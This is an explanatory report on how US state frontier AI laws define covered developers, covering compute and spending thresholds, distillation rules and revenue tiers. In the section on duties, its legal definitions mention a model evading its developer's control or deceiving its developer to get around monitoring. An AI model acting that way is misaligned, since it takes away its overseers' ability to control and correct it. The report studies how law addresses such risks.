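# How AI laws define a "large developer": spending thresholds, university exemptions and transfers of model rights

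## What do these laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI laws cover the most powerful general-purpose AI models and the organisations that train them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Broadly, developers must describe their models to the public and report serious incidents to a state office. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. None of the three acts limits how capable a model may be.

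Many thousands of companies, laboratories and individuals train AI models of some kind, and legislators did not want most of them writing safety plans, so the laws need a rule for who owes these duties. In the findings that open its act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, California's legislature said it aimed to track the risks of the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then have to legislate again. The boundary therefore reflects a guess about where the danger lies now and a view about who can afford to comply.

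California's act is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions. The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, but the legislature replaced its entire text before it took effect. The replacement, the amended RAISE Act, follows California's wording closely.

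### Training, compute and the 10^26 line

All three acts start from the model. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this across trillions of fragments of text. Every adjustment is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute.

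The American laws draw their line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a feel for the size:

compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so ten thousand of them would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the threshold. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of peak speed, so it would take more than nine months.

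Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because it has tended to rise with capability. But it does not directly measure what a finished model can do, and as training methods improve, a later model may match an earlier one with far less compute.

In the acts, a frontier model is a "foundation model" whose training used more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would presumably not qualify, however much compute its training used. After the first training run, developers usually fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower material) and apply reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks. The operations used for these steps and for other material modifications also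 count toward the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

### From the model to its developer

Coverage is then decided in two steps. The first is whether an organisation is a frontier developer, meaning that it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In California and New York the definition includes a person who "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can acquire duties on the day a training run begins, months before it has a model to publish anything about. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks those words, so it is less clear whether a developer halfway through a run is covered there.

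The second step is to determine whether a frontier developer is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

Three invented cases show why both steps matter. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that trains only small models has no duties under these acts. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a training run above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has the lighter duties. If a company with $600 million in revenue buys control of that start-up, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer, provided the buyer's revenue for the preceding year counts towards the total.

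New York's original RAISE Act measured a developer's size by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) compared this with California's revenue threshold. The amended act no longer includes the spending test, but some commentary still cites it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm memorandum on SB 315, attributed to New York both a $100 million cost condition and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm, which is also absent from the amended text.

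The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The test does not include revenue, so a start-up above the threshold has the same core duties as the largest technology company, whereas the American states divide developers above their threshold by size. The provider may argue that its model does not in fact present such risks, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold, but both exceptions also depend on the model.

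### The duties in each tier

Most of the duties refer to catastrophic risk, which the three state acts define alike. It means a material risk, which the developer could foresee, that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

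A critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, or any of several events short of that scale. These include the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

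In the table below, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means large frontier developers only.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
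| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All | Not in the act | All |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large | Large | Large |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | None | Large | Large |
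| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | None | Large, from 2028 |

The duties on all frontier developers are fairly light. A basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A developer that already publishes a "system card", the technical document that usually accompanies a major model, can put the information there. Incident reporting is more demanding, mainly because of the deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

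The main requirement of the heavier tier is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. The developer chooses its own answers, but they are binding, since failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. New York's wording is a little stricter than California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's act uses the word "approaches".

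Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, gets access to unredacted material, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The gap between the tiers is wider than the table suggests, because the main civil penalties, like the duty to write a framework, apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law in all three states but face none of these penalties. It could still face other legal action. In California, for example, an employee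 who suffers retaliation can sue any frontier developer and recover legal fees.

New York has a separate penalty for failing to register. The state code section in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts. The state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. However, this penalty applies to "any person" operating a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines. It most likely means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but the wording allows other readings.

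### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. The state's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department must publish a list of the developers that file, so the public will soon be able to see which companies consider themselves large.

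Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its duties start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) places the state disclosure and whistleblower duties in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028. Transparency reports and incident reports have no later date, so they presumably begin with the act. During 2027, large developers must therefore summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, although Illinois will not yet require them to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires one.

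Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three acts. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in these states as well as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate about who is covered, since a company that is a large frontier developer under California's law will almost always be one under New York's and Illinois's. The second fits the deadlines, audits and filings, which differ from state to state.

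### What a definition has to settle

Agreement among three states does not show that their test is the right one, and California's will be reviewed regularly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These standards are sensible for any such law, but they conflict with one another. Outsiders can look up a public company's revenue but usually cannot see its spending on compute, which may be a better measure of how serious a developer it is.

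Legislators have tried measuring a developer's size by its spending on compute and by its revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would combine revenue with spending on AI development. Each measure covers some organisations that the others miss.

Universities train models too, sometimes on publicly funded machines and sometimes in partnership with companies, so lawmakers must decide whether to exempt them. New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research, but California's has no such exemption.

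The laws' definitions apply to whoever trained the model, but a developer can sell a model, license it, or publish its weights for anyone to copy. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. However, a buyer that has never trained a frontier model does not clearly meet the definition of a frontier developer.

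## How did New York's $100 million spending test work?

Unlike the three current acts, New York's original RAISE Act had a single tier of duties, which applied only to a "large developer". Such a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, ten times the maximums in the amended act.

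Three definitions settled that, each resting on the one before it: compute cost, frontier model and large developer.

### Compute cost

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that Governor Hochul signed defines compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run. The developer calculates it from the average published US prices of cloud computing at the start of training.

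The result is a standard price, which may differ from what the developer paid. A company that owns its chips or has negotiated a cloud discount uses the same published prices as a company renting at the full rate. The price is also fixed on the date training starts, so if a run begins in January and cloud prices halve by June, the model's cost stays the same.

The test counts only the cost of computing for the "final training run". It excludes the many smaller runs that developers usually carry out first to compare data and settings, as well as large runs that fail and have to start again. It also excludes salaries, data and the computing needed to serve customers afterwards. A company that spends $60 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run therefore has a compute cost of $90 million. The developer assesses the cost itself, and the only requirement is that the assessment be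 reasonable, which raises the question of whether anyone else could check it.

### Two kinds of frontier model

A model could be a frontier model in either of two ways. The first required both more than 10^26 operations in training and a compute cost above $100 million.

The second way was through knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a large "teacher" model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the cost, so under a dollar threshold alone, a company could release a near-copy of a covered model without owing any duties for it. Under the original RAISE Act, a student was a frontier model if its teacher was a frontier model of the first kind and the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The student did not have to reach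 10^26 operations.

The act defined distillation narrowly. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the act did not say how similar they had to be. Many students are noticeably weaker than their teachers, so developers could have argued that their models fell outside the definition. The technique also had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right output. If the teacher only graded the student's attempts and the developer used those grades for reinforcement learning, the student was arguably outside the definition. Distilling a student from another student did not count, because the teacher had to be a model of the first kind.

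A company could have a frontier model of its own by distilling someone else's, without ever carrying out a training run near 10^26 operations.

### Large developer

A large developer was a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate in training frontier models". The definition also exempted universities doing academic research and moved the duties to anyone who bought all the rights in a model.

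Only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million. One reader missed this in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a blogger's guide to the bill. The reader worried about a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialised models and then let an intern distil a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The reader thought that only the $5 million floor on distilled models kept the fund from being a large developer. The fund would have fallen outside the definition even without that floor, because its specialised models were not frontier models.

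The total had no time limit. The test was whether a developer "has spent" the money, with no starting date, so spending from before the act would presumably have counted. The total also never reset. A company that distilled three models a year at $7 million each would have passed $100 million with its fifteenth model, in the fifth year, and would have stayed a large developer even if it never trained another.

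Two other state proposals from 2025 did set time limits. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* counted only spending in the preceding 12 months, so a company spending $21 million a year would never have reached its $100 million total. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* to a bill on AI developers counted only foundation models that cost at least $20 million and that an organisation had trained within the preceding five years. Under limits like these, the law eventually stops covering a company that has left the business.

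New York's $100 million threshold was also not adjusted for inflation. At 3% inflation a year, $100 million in 2030 would be worth about $86 million in 2025 money, so the test would slowly have become stricter in real terms. But the falling price of computing probably has a larger effect in the other direction, since each year $100 million buys a larger training run.

It is less clear whether spending outside New York counted. The act applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer might have argued that the cost of a model it kept out of New York did not count toward the total.

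### Four cases

Suppose a company spends $120 million on compute to train one model with more than 10^26 operations. That model is a frontier model, so this single training run satisfies both parts of the test. The company is a large developer because it has trained at least one frontier model and its total compute spending on frontier models is over $100 million.

A second company trains two models, each with slightly more than 10^26 operations and each costing $70 million. It has spent $140 million, more than the first company, but neither model costs over $100 million, so neither is a frontier model under the act. The company's total spending therefore counts as zero, and it has no duties. If it had spent the same $140 million on one run, the act would have covered it.

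This second case could well have arisen. H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $1.44 per chip-hour, that costs $100 million. At higher prices, every model above 10^26 operations also meets the dollar condition. At lower prices, some models above 10^26 operations don't meet it, and newer chips that do more work per dollar allow even larger models to fall below it. Another of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that a model costing $99 million would escape, and expected cheaper hardware to make this gap easier to exploit.

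The third company distils fifteen student models from another developer's frontier model, at $7 million each, and never trains a large model itself. Each student costs more than $5 million, so all fifteen are frontier models, assuming their capabilities are similar enough to the teacher's. Together they cost $105 million, which makes the company a large developer. With fourteen students, it would have spent $98 million and had no duties under the law.

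The fourth company distils three student models at $4 million each. None exceeds the $5 million floor, so the company has no frontier models and its total for the $100 million test is zero. The total would still be zero if it distilled thirty such models for $120 million.

These cases show that the $100 million total was redundant for most developers. The act used the same measure, compute cost, for the individual model and for the total. A model of the first kind had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so anyone who had trained one had already passed the total:

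total spending on frontier models ≥ cost of that one model > $100 million

The $100 million total could therefore only affect a developer whose frontier models were all distilled. It was an extra condition on top of having trained a frontier model, so it could not bring anyone into the act. It only excused companies that had distilled some fairly expensive student models but had not yet spent more than $100 million on them.

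Few companies, if any, were in that position when the bill passed. In June 2025 Mowshowitz thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. He also reported an estimate, produced by OpenAI's o3-pro, that no distilled model had yet cost $5 million, with the possible exception of Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In the same estimate, about six American companies would be training frontier models by 2029 and about six more would be distilling models for over $5 million each, starting with Cohere. Since the estimate came from an AI model, it is only a rough guide. But if it was right about the distillers, most of them would still have had no duties, because one or two distilled models at $5 million or $10 million would leave them far below the $100 million total.

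A $100 million spending total covers more companies when it counts a wider class of models. Michigan's bill also combined a $5 million model with a $100 million total, but it counted all foundation models, whether or not they used 10^26 operations. A company that trained two $70 million models within a year would therefore have been a large developer in Michigan but not in New York.

### Where the $100 million came from

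New York took the figure from SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled.

At first the bill had no dollar condition. It covered models trained with 10^26 operations, and models expected to be about as capable as 10^26 operations would have made a model in 2024. As training methods improved, the second part would still have covered models that reached the same ability with less compute. Critics said the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, responded at a public event by announcing that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as quoted in Transformer's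 *Wiener*.

The change gave supporters a simple answer to the charge that the bill would burden small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave this answer in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing that June. It pointed out that the bill's requirements applied only to models whose computing power cost over $100 million, and that only the legislature could change this figure. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027.

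Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill but disliked the change. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he objected to joining the two conditions with "and", writing that "effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead." He cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chips. As prices fell, he argued, the dollar condition would become the real threshold, and developers could train ever stronger models without reaching it. He did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the largest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. He also thought that after the change nobody could seriously claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses.

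Both of his points apply to New York. The $100 million condition did keep small companies out, but it would have let the strength of uncovered models rise over time. Letting that strength rise with the industry is reasonable if danger comes mainly from the very best models, but it is a serious flaw if danger comes from any model above some fixed level of ability, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when training it becomes cheaper.

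The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied its test to each model separately, with no cumulative total. Anyone who trained a covered model had a developer's duties. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the dollar threshold, a late addition, as a protection for the open-source ecosystem, since people who adapted a published model for less than $10 million would have no obligations. Unlike New York's figures, California's would have risen with inflation every year from 2026.

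Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted another passage, in which he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. These objections apply to any test based on size, and so apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which also leaves out small models.

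### From the first print to the signed text

When New York's legislature amends a bill, it reprints the bill with a new letter after its number. The RAISE Act began in March 2025 as S6953, became S6953-A and then S6953-B, and passed in June. Although other parts changed, every version used California's condition of 10^26 operations and $100 million for the first kind of frontier model, and added the cumulative total.

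| | First print (S6953) | Second print (S6953-A) | Signed text (S6953-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that counts | All used in training the model | All used in training the model | Final training run only |
| Prices | Average market prices | Average published market prices | Average published market prices |
| Minimum cost of a distilled frontier model | None | None | Over $5 million |
| Conditions for a large developer | One frontier model costing over $5 million, and over $100 million in total | Same as first print | One frontier model, and over $100 million in total |
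| Safety protocol before a first qualifying training run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly report of compute costs to the state | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalties (first, later) | 5%, then 15% of total compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |

The $5 million condition moved from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's first print, any model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model, even if it cost $200, but a large developer had to have at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. In the signed text, a distilled model had to cost more than $5 million to be a frontier model.

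All three prints give the same result in the four cases above, but not in every case. A company might distil one student for $6 million and 24 more for $4 million each, spending $102 million altogether. Under the first two prints, it would be a large developer, because all 25 students would be frontier models, one cost more than $5 million, and the total exceeded $100 million. Under the signed text, only the $6 million student counts, which leaves the company far below $100 million. Moving the $5 million condition therefore helped companies that make many cheap students. It also meant that a large developer no longer had to treat each of its own cheap students as a frontier model and write a safety protocol before releasing it.

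Compute cost had a bigger role in the first print than in the later ones. Under the first print, large developers would have reported their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and the maximum penalty would have been a share of that total. A developer with a total of $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation. The New York State Senate's second print replaced these with fixed penalties, which were lower for any developer whose total exceeded $200 million and higher for the rest. It also dropped the yearly report, which would have been the state's only routine way to learn how much a developer had spent.

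The signed text also removed a duty on newcomers. Under the first two prints, a company had to write a safety protocol before training its first qualifying model. In the signed text, a large developer was someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a newcomer had no duties until training was over.

Law firms have not always described the right print of the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* attributes to the original act a $5 million condition in the definition of large developer, a distillation rule with no minimum cost, a yearly audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. These provisions are all in the second print but not in the signed text. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives the definitions correctly. The confusion is understandable, since one of Mowshowitz's readers found that the Senate website's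 download link for the full bill led to the first version. The amended act's repeal clause, in the New York State Senate's bill S8828, names S6953-B, which confirms that this version became law.

### The end of the distillation rule

The spending test did not last long. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, the replacement bill followed on January 6, 2026, and cleared its second chamber on March 11. It removed the $100 million condition for a frontier model, the cumulative total and the distillation rule, leaving only the threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test for size.

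Under the amended act, a distilled model (the "student") is a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. Operations used to modify "a preceding foundation model" count towards that total, but a student is normally a new model, so the operations used to train its teacher presumably do not count. They may count if the developer makes the student by removing some of the teacher's weights and training the rest.

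The amendment therefore reversed the outcome for two of the four companies. The company with two $70 million models had no duties under the original act but is now a frontier developer, because both models used more than 10^26 operations. The company with fifteen distilled models was a large developer under the original act and now has no duties, unless one of its $7 million training runs somehow exceeds 10^26 operations.

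## Can training costs be measured, and can the test be avoided?

Under the original RAISE Act, a developer near New York's $100 million threshold would have had to calculate its own compute cost, and an attorney general who doubted the figure would have had to check it. Both would have had to use the average published US cloud price at the start of training, which the developer might never have paid.

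### One price for owners and renters

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, which they divide between their AI laboratories and other uses. A renter can read the cost of a training run off its invoices. An owner has to decide how many years to spread the purchase price of its chips over, and how much of the building and electricity to charge to one run. If the act had counted actual outlay, an owner could have lowered its measured cost through accounting choices.

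Measuring actual spending would also have favoured companies that design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e chip provides nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' profit margins but not Nvidia's. Google could therefore have trained a much larger model than its rivals before its spending reached $100 million. Under a test based on published prices, Google would presumably have had to value its chips at the rate its cloud business charges customers.

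Using cloud rental prices need not distort a cost estimate, even when the developer owns its chips. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own chips in Memphis, and Epoch AI estimated the cost in two ways. One multiplied about 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The other spread the chips' purchase price over their useful life, took the share that fell within the training run, and added the cost of electricity. Both gave a median of $490 million. But the estimates agree only at a rental price of about $2 an hour, and advertised prices are often well above that.

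### From operations to dollars

Turning a number of operations into a cost takes one formula:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, $100 million at $1.44 and $69 million at $1.

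The assumption that chips run at 40% of peak speed affects the estimate as much as the price does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) apply the same formula to two Chinese developers, using less generous assumptions. They assume that pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, reaches only 15% to 35% of peak speed, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. 10^26 operations would then cost about $120 million with the most favourable figures and about $560 million with the least favourable. So under the original act, an inefficient developer could have passed $100 million with a smaller model than an efficient one.

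Newer hardware changes the calculation again. AI Chip Wars (2026), a website about Nvidia's products, lists the newer B200 chip at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. The table below combines these speeds with 40% utilisation and early 2026 rental prices of $2.82 for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200. The prices come from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which describes a rental market index by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

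| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at early 2026 prices | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $196 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $99 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $114 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $57 million | $6.48 |

The 10^26 threshold treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. Switching to 8-bit numbers roughly halves the cost of each operation without changing the number of operations. On B200s, a 10^26 run in 8-bit would have cost about $57 million, so the resulting model would not have been a frontier model under the original act. That figure assumes 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for 8-bit training, but the cost stays below $100 million as long as utilisation is above about 23%. At 40%, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

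In late 2024, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* put the cost of any training run above 10^26 operations at more than $100 million, so SB 1047's dollar condition would have excluded none of these models in the short term. The paper predicted that cheaper compute would eventually change that, and described the condition as a guard against covering too many models. By early 2026, the condition would have excluded some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

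The gap would probably have kept growing. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar of chip spending has risen about 45% a year since 2023, before adjusting for inflation. If rental prices followed that trend, a run that costs $139 million today would cost less than $100 million in about eleven months. After five years, $100 million would buy about 4.6 × 10^26 operations on the same assumptions, and the switch to 8-bit would raise that number further.

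Rental prices, however, fall less smoothly. SemiAnalysis' H100 index dropped from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 until March 2026. A fixed-dollar test will therefore probably loosen in jumps, as developers move to new chips or number formats.

### Which published price?

The act's phrase "average published market prices" allowed very different cost estimates for the same training run. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis's index, which gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, put the H100 at $2.81 an hour. The middle half of prices for longer contracts, in which customers typically pay a quarter in advance, ranged from $1.45 to $2.00. A run of 69 million chip-hours costs $195 million at the index price and $101 million at the bottom of the contract range. Since a quarter of contract prices were even lower, some customers could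 probably have rented the chips for such a run for less than $100 million.

It is unclear whether contract prices would have counted. A developer could not have used a privately negotiated discount, because that is not a published price. But cloud companies also publish lower rates for customers who commit to a year or more, and a developer renting ten thousand chips for months could fairly argue that nobody in its position pays the hourly rate. The act also left open whether to average prices across cloud companies or across the chips they rent out, and whether the price had to be for the type of chip the developer used.

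Advertised prices tend to be higher than the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median of $3.53 an hour across 36 listings in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in an index of transactions. An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs $124 million at the first price and $96 million at the second. The legislature therefore probably made the test stricter when it added the word "published" in the bill's second print. The change could also have tied the test to prices at which nobody could rent a chip, since on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

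A better reference price for compute may emerge. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, asked for comments on compute futures contracts. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026), the commission described the compute market as fragmented, with most prices set in opaque deals between two parties. A futures market would need an agreed price for settling contracts, and a law could use the same price. Legislators could also name an existing index, but its publisher's choices would then affect which companies the law covers. SemiAnalysis, for example, publishes only a summary of its method and may revise the details.

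Under the original act, the developer made all these choices, and they only had to be reasonable, so several different answers could have met the standard. A developer that arrived at $96 million did not have to file its calculation or tell anyone that it had made one.

### What frontier training runs cost

The choice of price would not have mattered for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest figures give a total of about $130 million, and the highest about $1.2 billion. Mid-range figures give $400 million to $500 million, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

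Recent public figures mostly cover whole companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. If that share still holds, and if final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did in 2024, OpenAI will spend about $2.4 billion on final runs in 2026. This rough estimate covers all of OpenAI's models, but a single run could plausibly cost more than $1 billion. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

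The difficult cases would have come from companies just behind the leading developers. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some will be only slightly above 10^26, where a model can cost $60 million or $200 million depending on the choice of chip, number format and price.

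### The final run and the research before it

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material generated by other models) and models that the companies never released.

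These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to match each company's spending over a year to models released about a quarter later, and because a single MiniMax video model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Even so, these shares matter for a $100 million test, because they imply that a developer would spend between about $440 million and $1 billion on research compute for every $100 million of final training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. At OpenAI's ratio, only about $400 million of that would have gone to final training runs. Counting all compute would still leave out salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing frontier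 models in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

Counting only the final training run has two advantages. The run belongs to one model, whereas an experiment may inform several models or none, so a law that counted experiments would need a rule for dividing their cost. Counting only the final run also treats companies the same whether they do their own experiments or learn from others' results. Companies that learn from others can skip many experiments, as Denain and Wu point out, and still build a model that is just as capable and dangerous. But the cost of the final run is a poor guide to which companies can afford a safety team, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use a broader measure of spending.

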